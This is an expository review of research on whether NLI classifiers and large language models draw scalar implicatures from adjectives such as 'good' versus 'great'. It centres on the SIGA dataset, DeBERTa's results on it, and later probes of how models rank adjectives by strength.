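In other items, the rest of the sentence still expresses a reservation after "but not great" is removed, so its parts no longer fit together. Nizamani and colleagues give the example "It's good (but not great) and I'm not sure I'd pay $25 for it." Without the words in brackets, the speaker praises the thing and then hesitates over the price, using "and" where one would expect "but". A reader may suspect from the hesitation that it isn't great, or may just be puzzled. The experts removed sentences that no longer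 made sense but kept slightly unnatural ones like this.

The deletion has an advantage over writing new sentences because the test item keeps the writer's choice of noun, the surrounding story and any hints about how much the difference matters. The noun alone can change the implicature rate for warm/hot by nearly 50 points, so this variety is valuable even though some of the resulting English is awkward.

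### Mostly good and great

Nizamani and colleagues split the 775 items from the five most frequent pairs into a training set and an in-domain test. The other 234 items became the out-of-domain test, which shows whether a model can apply what it has learned to new pairs. Good/great makes up over half of the training items, so a high score on the in-domain test largely shows that a model can handle this one pair. This also leaves few training items from which a model could learn how pairs differ.

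The out-of-domain test is more varied, but many of its adjective pairs have very few items. According to the paper's text it has 23 pairs, but the appendix lists only 22, and their counts add up to the full 234 items. Big/huge has 43 items, good/best 28 and clean/spotless 15. Nine pairs have fewer than five items, and three of those have only one.

This is too little data to measure scalar diversity. If half of the big/huge items were contradictions, the standard error of that share would be about eight points, and it would be much larger for most of the other pairs. The totals are more reliable. Contradictions make up 99 of the 234 out-of-domain items (42%) and 376 of the 775 others (49%). That difference could be due to chance.

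Some of the unfamiliar pairs also contain familiar words. Good/best and great/best together have 30 items, and a model's training data will contain both "good" and "great" many times. Good/best is also an odd scale, because the best item in a bad group may not be good.

Three other pairs are doubtful as scales. Small/little and big/large are nearly synonyms, and people who write "small but not little" may be drawing a distinction of tone or meaning unrelated to size. SIGA treats "strange" as stronger than "unusual", but the ranking published by de Melo and Bansal puts it lower. These pairs account for only 12 items, so they hardly affect the overall results.

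A more serious limit is that every SIGA pair has the weak adjective in the premise and the strong one in the hypothesis. IMPPRES also includes the reverse order and negated versions, which showed that BERT treated the adjectives on a scale as synonyms. In SIGA, a model that treated "good" and "great" as synonyms would answer "entailment" every time and be correct on about 41% of items. A model that called any change of adjective a contradiction would be correct on about 47%. Neither model would have to distinguish the stronger word from the weaker one, so a model's score means little without a breakdown by label.

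### What a single label leaves out

Each item in SIGA has one label, as though all readers would understand the passage the same way. Nizamani and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and suggest studying the disagreements in their raw ratings.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness and averages out as more people answer. But readers can also split into groups that give different answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that for 20% of their sentence pairs, the ratings had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight.

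Raters disagreed more when they saw more context in a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related one. Raters saw only the two words, only the two sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the changed sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

Long passages tire raters, and tired raters give more scattered answers, so part of the increase may be noise. But the advantage of a model with several peaks over a single bell curve also grew, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs, which random scatter should not cause.

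In one of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's examples, people who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one might or might not go with the other. When people were given a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most decided that there was no picnicking, while a smaller group still left the question open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that context gives people more material for inferences about what the writer had in mind, and that people don't all draw the same ones. The preceding sentences in SIGA make the passages more natural, but they may not make readers agree more.

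The majority rule can hide such splits. Suppose readers in general divide evenly between "contradiction" and "entailment" for the shows, and five of them rate the item. At least three must agree, so the item always passes a rule of "at least 60%", and chance decides which label it gets. The experts may have corrected some labels of this kind, but if the passage supports both readings, there is no single correct label.

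A model can lose points on such an item for choosing the reading that half the population prefers. It can also gain full marks for being far too sure. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore want to score models against the whole distribution of human answers, for example by cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(label) × log q(label)

Here p is the share of people who choose each label, q is the probability that the model gives it, and lower scores are better. In an invented example, 60% of readers choose contradiction, 10% neutral and 30% entailment. A model with exactly these probabilities scores 0.90, using natural logarithms. A model that gives contradiction 98% and the other labels 1% each scores 1.85. Both models are correct by ordinary accuracy.

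Training on single labels does not seem to teach models where people disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained BERT on each of their five datasets and compared its probabilities with the human answers, using only pairs where BERT predicted the majority label. The average cross-entropy score was 0.37, but it would have been about 0.03 if people's answers had followed BERT's probabilities.

Scoring a model this way takes many more ratings than a majority vote does. If 60% of readers would answer "contradiction", the share among five raters has a standard error of about 22 points. With 39 raters, the average in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, it falls to about 8 points.

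## What DeBERTa got right and wrong on SIGA

Nizamani and colleagues used SIGA to test whether an NLI model draws scalar implicatures from adjectives without any training on them. They also tested whether a few hundred examples would teach it to, and whether it would then do the same with adjectives outside those examples.

The model was DeBERTa-large, a 350-million-parameter relative of BERT that improves on BERT's attention mechanism, the part that relates the words of a text to each other. It was a strong choice for this kind of task in 2024, with over 90% accuracy on MNLI and good earlier results on presuppositions. The researchers did not test generative models such as GPT-4 or Llama 2, which already existed, so their results describe a fairly small specialized classifier.

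### Before and after 600 examples

The base model was fine-tuned only on MNLI. The second version is the base model fine-tuned further on SIGA's 600 training items, for three passes. Of these items, 336 have the pair good/great. The rest have small/tiny (86), uncomfortable/painful (79), uncommon/rare (72) or possible/practical (27).

Both versions then labelled three sets of sentence pairs: 175 in-domain items with the same five adjective pairs, 234 out-of-domain items with other adjective pairs, and the MNLI test items. Accuracy is the percentage of items for which the model's label matched the dataset's. The researchers also gave an F1 score for each label, which combines precision (how many of the model's "contradiction" answers were right, for example) with recall (how many of the actual contradictions it found):

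F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 100 when written as a percentage, and it is high only if precision and recall are both fairly high.

| Test items | Model | Accuracy | F1, contradiction | F1, neutral | F1, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGA in-domain | MNLI only | 37.7 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 59.2 |
| SIGA in-domain | MNLI + SIGA | 57.1 | 62.8 | 33.3 | 56.5 |
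| SIGA in-domain | Always "contradiction" | 48.7 | 65.4 | 0 | 0 |
| SIGA out-of-domain | MNLI only | 42.3 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 65.2 |
| SIGA out-of-domain | MNLI + SIGA | 52.6 | 54.3 | 19.6 | 58.7 |
| SIGA out-of-domain | Always "contradiction" | 42.3 | 59.5 | 0 | 0 |
| MNLI | MNLI only | 91.3 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| MNLI | MNLI + SIGA | 87.1 | 88.7 | 80.5 | 90.6 |

The researchers report only one baseline, a program that always answers "contradiction". They call it the majority baseline because "contradiction" is the most common label in the training data.

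Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 19 points on the familiar adjective pairs and 10 points on the new ones, both statistically significant gains. Nizamani and colleagues describe the gains as similarly large, which is true of the F1 score for contradiction but not of accuracy.

### The base model treats "good" and "great" as the same

The scores and the number of items with each label are enough to work out how often the model gave each answer. For the out-of-domain items, the counts are:

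| Label | Items with this label | Base model's answers (correct) | Fine-tuned model's answers (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 99 | 6 (3) | 100 (54) |
| Neutral | 24 | 60 (5) | 27 (5) |
| Entailment | 111 | 168 (91) | 107 (64) |
| Total | 234 | 234 (99) | 234 (123) |

The base model mostly answered "entailment", as if "These shows were great" followed from "These shows were good". It gave that answer for 168 of the 234 out-of-domain items and 133 of the 175 in-domain items. It identified seven of the 184 contradictions in the two sets.

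DeBERTa's answers didn't fit a literal reading of the adjectives either. The model answered "neutral" for only about a quarter of the items, and just six of these 97 answers matched the dataset's labels.

On the out-of-domain items, the base model and the baseline each got 99 right, but mostly on different items. The baseline's correct answers were all contradictions, while 91 of the base model's were entailments. A program that always answered "entailment" would have got 111 right, and would also have beaten the base model in-domain, by 73 to 66.

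Nizamani and colleagues looked for the cause in MNLI. Jeretič and colleagues had read only a small sample of the dataset, but Nizamani and colleagues searched all of it for pairs in which different adjectives modify the same noun phrase, as in "I saw a good movie" and "I saw a great movie". They found 1,771 such pairs, about 0.4% of MNLI. In almost all of them, the adjectives were meant as synonyms, such as "small" and "little", or were ordinals, such as "first" and "second".

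The researchers suggest that the model learned a shortcut from these pairs, which is to answer "entailment" whenever two sentences differ only in adjectives from the same scale. This would also fit the results on IMPPRES, where BERT treated such adjectives as synonyms.

The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Another possible cause is that a SIGA hypothesis repeats the last sentence of the premise with one word changed. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showed in 2019 that models trained on MNLI tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, even if it doesn't follow. Retraining the model on MNLI without the 1,771 pairs would help separate the two explanations. If the base model still answered "entailment" to most SIGA items, those pairs could not be the main reason.

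### Whether the model just says "contradiction" more often

The most striking change in the results is the rise in F1 for contradiction, from 8.9 to 62.8 in-domain and from 5.7 to 54.3 out-of-domain. But the program that always answers "contradiction" scores higher on both sets, with 65.4 and 59.5, because its perfect recall makes up for its many false alarms. A model that rarely answers "contradiction" can therefore raise its F1 a lot by giving that answer more often, without getting better at telling which items call for it.

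Nizamani and colleagues reject this worry. They acknowledge that many answers on SIGA changed to "contradiction", but reply that the fine-tuned model "predicted a lot more neutral and entailment labels than the base model". They add that its answers on MNLI changed in many different ways.

The first part of this reply cannot be true of SIGA. On the out-of-domain items, "neutral" answers fell from 60 to 27 and "entailment" answers from 168 to 107, while "contradiction" answers rose from 6 to 100. On the in-domain items, "contradiction" answers rose from 5 to about 103, and the other two answers became less common. The researchers may have been describing MNLI, but the worry is mainly about SIGA.

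The counts support a better reply. Suppose someone gave out the fine-tuned model's 100 "contradiction", 27 "neutral" and 107 "entailment" answers at random among the 234 out-of-domain items. The expected number of correct answers would be

100 × 99/234 + 27 × 24/234 + 107 × 111/234 ≈ 96

with a standard error of about 7. The model got 123 right, nearly four standard errors more. So it did not just answer "contradiction" more often, but had some ability to pick the right items. Of its 100 "contradiction" answers, 54 were correct, compared with an expected 42 for random choices.

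That ability is modest, since the model still missed 45 of the 99 contradictions and wrongly answered "contradiction" 46 times. It got five of the 24 neutral items right both before and after fine-tuning, so its F1 score for neutral rose from 11.9 to 19.6 only because it gave fewer wrong "neutral" answers.

Fine-tuning lowered the F1 score for entailment on both sets. The base model had found most of the entailments because it answered "entailment" so often. The fine-tuned model found fewer, but a larger share of its "entailment" answers were right (60% out-of-domain, up from 54%).

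### How far chance could account for the scores

An accuracy of 57.1% on 175 items has a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 64%. An accuracy of 52.6% on 234 items has a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 59%. The in-domain baseline is just below the first interval, and the out-of-domain baseline is well below the second.

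The baseline and the model answered the same items, so an item-by-item comparison is better. In-domain, the model was right and the baseline wrong on 41 items, and the reverse happened on 26. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the fine-tuned model did not clearly beat a program that always gives the same answer, even on adjective pairs it had trained on.

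Out-of-domain, the corresponding split was 69 to 45, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. However, the most common label in this set is "entailment", not "contradiction". Always answering "entailment" gives an accuracy of 47.4%, only five points below the model's, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

These comparisons are consistent with the evidence that the fine-tuned model learned something. A program that always gives the same answer can have decent accuracy if one label is common, even though it can't distinguish one item from another. Macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, reflects this failure better than accuracy does. Out-of-domain, it is 44 for the fine-tuned model, 28 for the base model and about 20 for a program that always answers "contradiction". The in-domain figures are 51, 24 and 22.

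The paper reports one score for each version of the model on each test. The results of fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can vary with random choices, such as the order of the examples. Repeating the fine-tuning several times would have shown how much of the gain came from such choices, which the confidence intervals do not account for.

### What the model may have learned instead

There are easier ways to predict some of the labels than drawing the inference. To establish that DeBERTa learned the inference, one would have to show that its "contradiction" answers depend on the writer's choice of the weaker adjective.

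A model could do well on the in-domain items by memorizing the most common label for each adjective pair. If readers usually inferred "not painful" from "uncomfortable" but seldom inferred "not rare" from "uncommon", a model could learn this from the training data and ignore the rest of the passage. A simple program could do the same, and its score would be a more useful baseline than the score from giving the same answer for every pair.

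This method doesn't work for new pairs, so the out-of-domain gain is the best evidence that the model learned something general. None of the 600 training items contrasts "dim" with "dark" or "interesting" with "fascinating". If the model handles these pairs better after fine-tuning, it must be combining what it learned from SIGA with what it learned about the words in earlier training.

Still, 50 of the 234 out-of-domain items have an adjective that also appears in a training pair. The model might also have learned to answer "entailment" when two adjectives are close in meaning, as in big/large, and "contradiction" when they are further apart. That would bring it closer to human behaviour, since people draw the inference more often when the terms are far apart, but the model could do it without using the context.

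A model could also use shortcuts in the context. If it detects criticism, such as the remark about "very mixed" opinions, it could reject the hypothesis for that reason and match the readers' judgments without drawing a scalar implicature.

Testing for such shortcuts is standard practice in NLI. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI correctly because crowd workers had left clues in the sentences they wrote for each label. SIGA's hypotheses don't have that weakness, but they do contain the strong adjective and the noun, either of which might help predict the label.

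Three further runs would have shown much more about what DeBERTa learned. The first would give the model only the hypothesis, and the second would blank out the weak adjective in the passage. If the model did nearly as well without the word "good", its answers could hardly depend on the writer's choice of that word. The third would use the adjective items in IMPPRES, which include the reversed pairs missing from SIGA. These items would show whether the fine-tuned model has learned that "great" is stronger than "good", or just rejects replacing one with the other more often than before.

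### Why 57% is not as far from 91% as it looks

Nizamani and colleagues conclude from the performance gap between SIGA and MNLI that scalar implicatures are still hard for NLI models. The gap is large, but part of it probably comes from the labels.

During the expert annotation, the first author labelled 1,100 items without seeing the crowd's majority label and agreed with it on 66% of them. This is the closest the paper comes to a human score. It is not an exact ceiling for the model, because the second author then settled most of the disagreements, and the final labels may be more reliable than the crowd's. But 91% is not a realistic target if a researcher who knows the task well agrees with the crowd only two-thirds of the time.

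The crowd workers' answers to MNLI items also show that some of the noise in SIGA comes from turning slider positions into labels, and no model can predict that noise. The researchers used only items on which all five original MNLI annotators had agreed, and they fitted each worker's cut-off points to these same items. Even so, the workers' slider ratings matched the original labels with an average F1 of only 82.

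The fall in MNLI accuracy from 91.3% to 87.1% is a clearer sign of trouble. The model made about one and a half times as many errors as before. Fine-tuning on 600 items about adjectives had changed its answers to unrelated sentences. Nizamani and colleagues conclude that the training altered more than the weights involved in scalar implicature.

SIGA's mix of labels may explain some of the drop in MNLI performance. About a third of MNLI items are neutral, but only 77 of the 600 SIGA training items are. A model that learns from SIGA that "neutral" is rarely correct will do worse on MNLI, and the F1 score for neutral did fall the most, from 87.7 to 80.5. Mixing MNLI items into the SIGA training data might have prevented much of this, but the paper reports no such test.

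### SIGA scores since 2024

The later SIGA results come from two models based on ModernBERT, a newer model of the same general type as BERT. sileod's *Tasksource* collection lists both with January 2025 dates. Both were trained on a large collection of inference datasets that includes SIGA. The smaller model scores 53% accuracy on SIGA and 87% on MNLI, according to tasksource's *ModernBERT base nli*. The larger model scores 57% and 89%, according to its Hugging Face model card.

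The cards don't list which SIGA items the test used, so the new models can't be compared closely with DeBERTa. Always answering "contradiction" would score 45% on the two test sets combined, as would always answering "entailment". The new models did better than that, but training on so many other inference tasks evidently didn't greatly improve their performance on this one.

Both models did almost perfectly on another adjective test, the Adjective Scale Probe, scoring 99% and 100%. Liu, Xiang and Ding generated its questions semi-automatically to test how models interpret adjectives of degree. Its regular patterns are probably easier to learn than the judgments of SIGA's readers. The two models also did poorly on NOPE, the collection of presuppositions from natural text, scoring 44% and 56%. For both SIGA and NOPE, people judged what a reader would conclude from real passages.

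As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a SIGA score for a generative model. One reason may be that NLI is now rarely used to test such models. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that no paper announcing a large language model had included an NLI benchmark since the 2020 paper on GPT-3. It tested six models on five NLI benchmarks and found that the benchmarks still distinguished better models from worse ones, though the models needed at least one worked example to do reasonably well.

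Some papers that cite SIGA have other aims. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on sentences like "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", and took its adjectives from a different dataset. A survey, *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), mistakenly lists SIGA among datasets whose labels follow from linguistic theory. The mistake matters for anyone who uses the scores, because if theory had fixed the labels, every SIGA item would be labelled a contradiction, and a model that always answered "contradiction" would get a perfect score.

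The closest test of generative models has this kind of label. *SIPeN* (Sano, Doi and colleagues, 2025) took sentences from 108 personal stories on English-language blogs and replaced a word with a stronger or weaker one, so that "warm soup to all finishers", for example, became "hot soup to all finishers". The models were given the preceding part of the story and asked whether the context implied the new sentence, with "yes", "no" and "maybe" as the possible answers. The pragmatic answer was always "no". The literal answer was "maybe" for a stronger word and "yes" for a weaker one.

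Only 39 of the 1,076 items test adjectives, from the scales warm/hot, good/excellent and cool/cold:

| Model | Pragmatic answers | Literal answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.4% | 20.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 28.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.8% | 17.9% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 53.8% | 15.4% | 30.8% |

GPT-4o gave the pragmatic answer to 87% of the items with numbers but to only seven of the 39 with adjectives. More than half of its answers to the adjective items matched neither reading. When the new sentence has the stronger adjective, such an answer means the model inferred "hot soup" from "warm soup", much as the base DeBERTa inferred "great" from "good".

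Sano and colleagues count this as an error, but people might not. SIGA's readers accepted the stronger adjective almost as often as they rejected it. If readers of the blog stories behave similarly, the larger Llama model's 54% could be closer to human judgment than a perfect score would be, but we can't tell without human answers to the same items. The sample is also small (a score near 50% has a standard error of about eight points), and all four models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

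## Whether models know which adjective is stronger

A listener can infer "not great" from "good" only by treating "great" as the stronger word. After training on MNLI, BERT and DeBERTa treated such pairs as synonyms, so they may have failed at this step, before any reasoning about what the speaker meant. But a model that gives the wrong label may still encode which word is stronger in its internal vectors, without using that information to label sentences.

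### Strength as a direction among word vectors

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for the order in BERT-base, the smaller version of the 2018 model, without any fine-tuning. Their best method works as follows:

1. Take web sentences that contain one word from a scale, such as "pretty", and swap in the others, such as "beautiful" and "gorgeous". Keep the ten sentences in which all the words fit best.
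2. In each sentence, subtract BERT's vector for the mildest word from its vector for the most extreme one. "Pretty" and "gorgeous" are both about beauty, so the subtraction should cancel most of that and leave the difference in strength.
3. Average the result over the ten sentences, and then over many scales, to get a single vector d.
4. Score any other adjective by the cosine of the angle between its vector and d. A higher cosine means a stronger word.

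In symbols:

d = average over scales of (v_extreme − v_mild)

strength(a) = cos(v_a, d)

Suppose word vectors had only three numbers, for beauty, temperature and strength. If "pretty" is (5, 0, 1) and "gorgeous" is (5, 0, 4), subtracting the first from the second gives (0, 0, 3). If "warm" is (0, 5, 1) and "hot" is (0, 5, 3), their cosines with this difference are 0.20 and 0.51, so a vector made from words about beauty ranks two words about temperature correctly. Real BERT-base vectors have 768 numbers, and none of them simply stands for strength.

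Garí Soler and Apidianaki used the rankings of de Melo and Bansal and two crowdsourced datasets. They computed d on one dataset and tested it on another, leaving out any scale whose mildest or most extreme word also appeared in the test data. The table gives the best result of each method, as the percentage of pairs it ordered correctly:

| Method | De Melo and Bansal | Crowd | Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|
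| BERT-base vectors | 64.6 | 73.9 | 93.4 |
| word2vec, with one fixed vector per word | 63.3 | 65.7 | 80.3 |
| Treating the rarer word as stronger | 57.5 | 60.6 | 75.4 |

The first dataset is hard partly because 44% of its scales contain ties, which a continuous score almost never predicts. The Wilkinson set has only 61 pairs. The BERT figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever of the model's 12 layers did best on the test. BERT still beat the rule that rarer words are stronger on all three sets. This comparison matters because the mildest word on a scale is more common than the most extreme one about three-quarters of the time, so a measure that seems to track strength could be tracking rarity.

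A vector made from the single pair good/awesome did nearly as well as one averaged over a whole dataset, so scales for quite different properties seem to share a direction.

Knowing the order helped less in a test on 123 short exchanges, such as the question "Was it a good ad?" and the reply "It was a great ad". Garí Soler and Apidianaki counted the reply as a "yes" if its adjective was at least as strong as the one in the question, and as a "no" otherwise. This rule builds in the scalar implicature, because it counts "It was a good ad" as a "no" to "Was it a great ad?" With the best version of the vectors, the rule got 91 exchanges right, compared with 85 for always answering "yes".

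So BERT's vectors at least partly encode the order of strength. But researchers extracted it with a calculation they designed, which doesn't show that BERT uses the order when it compares two sentences.

### An inference test for the scale alone

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2023), in *Adjective Scale Probe*, tested whether models use it. They wrote templates for eight kinds of sentence pair and generated 1,000 pairs of each kind. These are some examples:

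| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The rod is gigantic | The rod is big | entailment |
| The rod is big | The rod is gigantic | not entailment |
| The rod is big | The rod is very big | not entailment |
| The rod is big | The rod is excellent | not entailment |
| The rod is not small | The rod is big | not entailment |

The test merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so a model can correctly reject the inference from "big" to "gigantic" just by knowing that "gigantic" is stronger, without drawing any implicature.

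The MNLI-trained versions of BERT and DeBERTa failed, as did T0, a generative model not trained on NLI. On all eight tests, the best model scored no more than ten points above a program that always gives the same answer. All the models tended to infer both "gigantic" and "very big" from "big".

Both mistakes make sense if the models tend to accept any hypothesis that repeats most of the premise, a pattern that earlier work had found in models trained on MNLI. Taking "gigantic" for a synonym of "big" would not explain the second mistake, because a model that did so would still have no reason to accept "very big".

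In another task, people and models judged whether a rod of a certain length, such as 110 cm, is long, given that a 120 cm rod is long and an 80 cm rod is short. People accepted every length above 120 cm, and between 100 and 120 cm they were more willing to accept longer rods. The models mostly accepted only 120 cm, the length named in the premise, and not greater lengths such as 130 cm.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa on 6,000 items from three of the eight tests, using only half of the adjectives in the sentence pairs without numbers. The models scored about 100% on the ordering test with the other half. Fine-tuning could teach them to accept the step from a stronger word to a weaker one and reject the reverse, but not which of two unseen words was stronger. They must have learned that from their earlier training on ordinary text. A shortcut based on rarity would probably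 not get close to 100%, and the researchers ran control experiments to rule out other superficial cues.

This answers the question that Jeretič and colleagues left open, whether explicit training could get a model to respect the order of adjectives by strength. But the benefit was narrow, because on sentence pairs without numbers the models still failed the kinds of test they hadn't trained on, such as "big" with "very big". On pairs with numbers, DeBERTa-large did generalize to "very", "relatively" and "not".

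Ranking adjectives correctly by strength doesn't guarantee good results on SIGA either, since the two ModernBERT models from 2025 did almost perfectly on the Adjective Scale Probe but poorly on SIGA.

### Adverbs and the pull of "not"

Adverbs like "sometimes" and "always" also form scales, and they may be harder to learn from text. People talk about hot coffee in somewhat different contexts from warm coffee, but "always" and "never" fit almost anywhere. In *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023) tested 24 such adverbs. Their best vector method, using BERT-large, ordered 64% of pairs correctly.

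They also had BERT-large and RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, fill the gap in sentences such as "If it is often special, then it is at least ___ special", where "sometimes" is right and "always" is wrong. BERT-large was right 35% of the time and RoBERTa 42%. These scores were low largely because both models kept putting in "not", which contradicts the rest of the sentence. When the researchers ignored negative words and took the next suitable adverb on each model's list, both models' accuracy rose to 88%.

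That 88% probably overstates the models' ability. They favoured common adverbs such as "very", which were correct in many of the sentences. They also did better when the gap needed a stronger adverb than when it needed a weaker one, although both versions test the same logical relation. Lorge and Pierrehumbert conclude that neither model had a general grasp of the logic.

### How strong is "strong"?

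Someone can know which of two adjectives is stronger without knowing where each one starts to apply. A listener who infers "not hot" from "warm" needs at least a rough idea of both thresholds.

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) estimated thresholds for "strong" from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing program code. The prompt described a tug-of-war game in which players' strengths average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The model had to translate "Jack is strong" into a line of code meaning that Jack's strength exceeds some number θ. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave this line for θ = 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. About 30 people in each of two experiments also read the same sentences and set the threshold on a slider.

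The model's thresholds resembled people's for "strong" and for qualified versions such as "very strong". They also shifted with the comparison class. When the prompt gave beginners, intermediate players and professionals different average strengths, the model matched people on 17 of 18 sentences, including some that identified the class only indirectly, such as "for someone new to the game".

In the first experiment, the model matched people on only half of the negated sentences, such as "Jack is not weak". In a parallel set about how weak Jack was, with sentences such as "Jack is weak" and "Jack is not strong", it matched people only on the control, "Jack has at most average strength". It tended to set the upper limit for a weak player too high.

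"Matched" here means that the model's probabilities were significantly closer to people's answers than the same probabilities shuffled among the thresholds. This is a fairly weak test, because a curve that peaks in roughly the right place can pass it. But the contrast between "strong" and "not strong" is relevant to implicature tests. The usual question there is whether the speaker thinks that something is *not* brilliant or *not* hot, and a model that handles "brilliant" well could still get that question wrong.

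Newer models do better on thresholds. Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, tested 11 generative models on the task with numbers, including GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They told the models that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then asked them to judge plants of 40 different heights. For plain "tall" in English, GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 and Gemini's at 0.96. Most of the 11 models also set a higher threshold for "very tall" than for "tall", as people do.

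Models and people responded differently to "slightly tall" and "relatively tall". Human acceptance peaked in the middle of the range, at around 110 cm, and then fell, while the models' acceptance rose with plant height. People treated "slightly tall" as having both a minimum and a maximum height, but the models' responses reflected only a minimum. This resembles the difference between the pragmatic and literal readings of "warm".

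However, people completed the sentence "A slightly tall plant is between __ cm and __ cm", which required them to give an upper limit, while the models judged one height at a time and were told to say whether the premise entailed the hypothesis. This can't fully explain why their answers differed, because people completed the same kind of sentence for "very tall" and their answers didn't show the same peak. But it may have made the models look more literal than they would have if they had been asked the same question as people.

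### Good at the scale, worse at the inference

Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, tested four models that can follow instructions on both the scale and the implicature: GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), Falcon-7B, and two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, xl and the larger xxl. They also examined the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa.

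The researchers first tested whether models could match adjectives to the right scale. For BERT and RoBERTa, they represented each scale by the sum of the vectors for its weakest and strongest words, and looked for the scale closest to a given adjective. BERT-large scored 0.81 on the Crowd dataset, where 1 means that the right scale always came first. This method favors words at the ends of a scale, because their own vectors are part of the sum. When the researchers instead compared each adjective with all the words on a scale except itself, the score fell to 0.48.

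The generative models completed phrases such as "warm, if not ...". An answer counted as correct if any of the model's five most likely words was on the same scale in the dataset. GPT-4 succeeded for 54%, 27% and 50% of the adjectives in the three datasets. These figures probably understate GPT-4's knowledge, since a sensible completion counts as wrong if the dataset's list doesn't include it.

To test strength, Lin and colleagues compared phrases such as "good but not awesome" and "awesome but not good". Flan-T5 and Falcon passed if they found the first phrase more probable, while GPT-4 had to say which phrase was more natural. The researchers tried 34 phrase patterns. The table uses the results for which they chose the pattern on other datasets, averaged over the three test sets, and puts them beside the scores for the implicature:

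| Model | Pairs ordered correctly | Implicature, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 0.695 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 67% | 0.779 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 64% | 0.816 |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 0.464 |

Falcon did worst on both adjective ordering and the implicature. Among the other three models, the better a model was at ordering adjectives, the worse it did on the implicature. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that doing better on one task doesn't guarantee doing better on the other.

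The implicature test used 152 adjective pairs from three studies of scalar diversity. For example, the models read that their friend Mary says "The problem is hard", and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether they would conclude that Mary thinks the problem is not unsolvable. The correct answer was "yes" for only 37 pairs, those for which at least half of about 40 human participants had drawn the inference.

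With so few "yes" items, accuracy would overstate the ability of a model that always says "no". It would be right on 115 of the 152 pairs, or 76%, without drawing any implicatures, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.43.

One of the models, Falcon, seems to have behaved this way. Lin and colleagues tried several ways of turning a model's probabilities into an answer. The simplest counted a "yes" only if the model gave that word a probability of at least one half. Falcon scored 0.458, 0.421 and 0.425 on the three sets by this method, exactly what a program that always answers "no" would score. When the researchers looked only at whether "yes" was more probable than "no", Falcon's scores on two of the sets matched those of a program that always answers "yes".

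### Why GPT-4 kept saying "no"

GPT-4 also answered "no" for at least 90% of the pairs, but its few "yes" answers were mostly correct. Its F1 scores on the three sets are consistent with a total of 12 to 15 "yes" answers, of which 11 or 12 were correct. It therefore missed about two-thirds of the pairs for which most people draw the inference. Its accuracy would have been about 82%, compared with 76% for always answering "no".

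This pattern suggests that GPT-4 could identify the clearest cases but had a higher threshold than people for answering "yes". Lin and colleagues corrected for this kind of bias in the other models. They measured how likely each model was to answer "yes" to prompts with placeholders instead of sentences, adjusted its probabilities accordingly, and reported whichever method gave the best result. They couldn't do this for GPT-4 because they had no access to its probabilities. Without the correction, Flan-T5-xl scored 0.695, the same as GPT-4. Flan-T5-xxl scored 0.812 even without it, so its lead over GPT-4 doesn't depend on the correction.

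As a baseline, the researchers used a simple statistical model that predicts people's answers from surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the strong word is. It scored 0.709. GPT-4 scored 0.014 lower, a difference that means little with 152 items.

The researchers also let GPT-4 explain its answer on one pair where people confidently say "yes". The question was whether, according to Mary, who says "It is likely", it is not certain. GPT-4 replied "Not necessarily", explaining that "likely" suggests a high probability but "does not explicitly rule out certainty", so Mary might believe that it is certain.

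This is logically correct, since Mary could add "in fact, it's certain". GPT-4 may therefore have judged what must follow from Mary's words, when the researchers wanted to know what she probably thinks. If so, its "no" is weak evidence that it can't draw the inference.

Lin and colleagues reply that they were comparing GPT-4 with people, and that it was less obvious to the participants that an implicature can be taken back. This is partly fair, because people took "would you conclude" as a question about Mary, and a model that treats it as a logic exercise has misinterpreted the question. But that is a different mistake from failing to infer that a speaker who says "likely" is probably not certain. Asking for the chance that Mary is certain would distinguish the two mistakes, and would also show whether GPT-4 gives a lower number for likely/certain than for pairs such as small/tiny.

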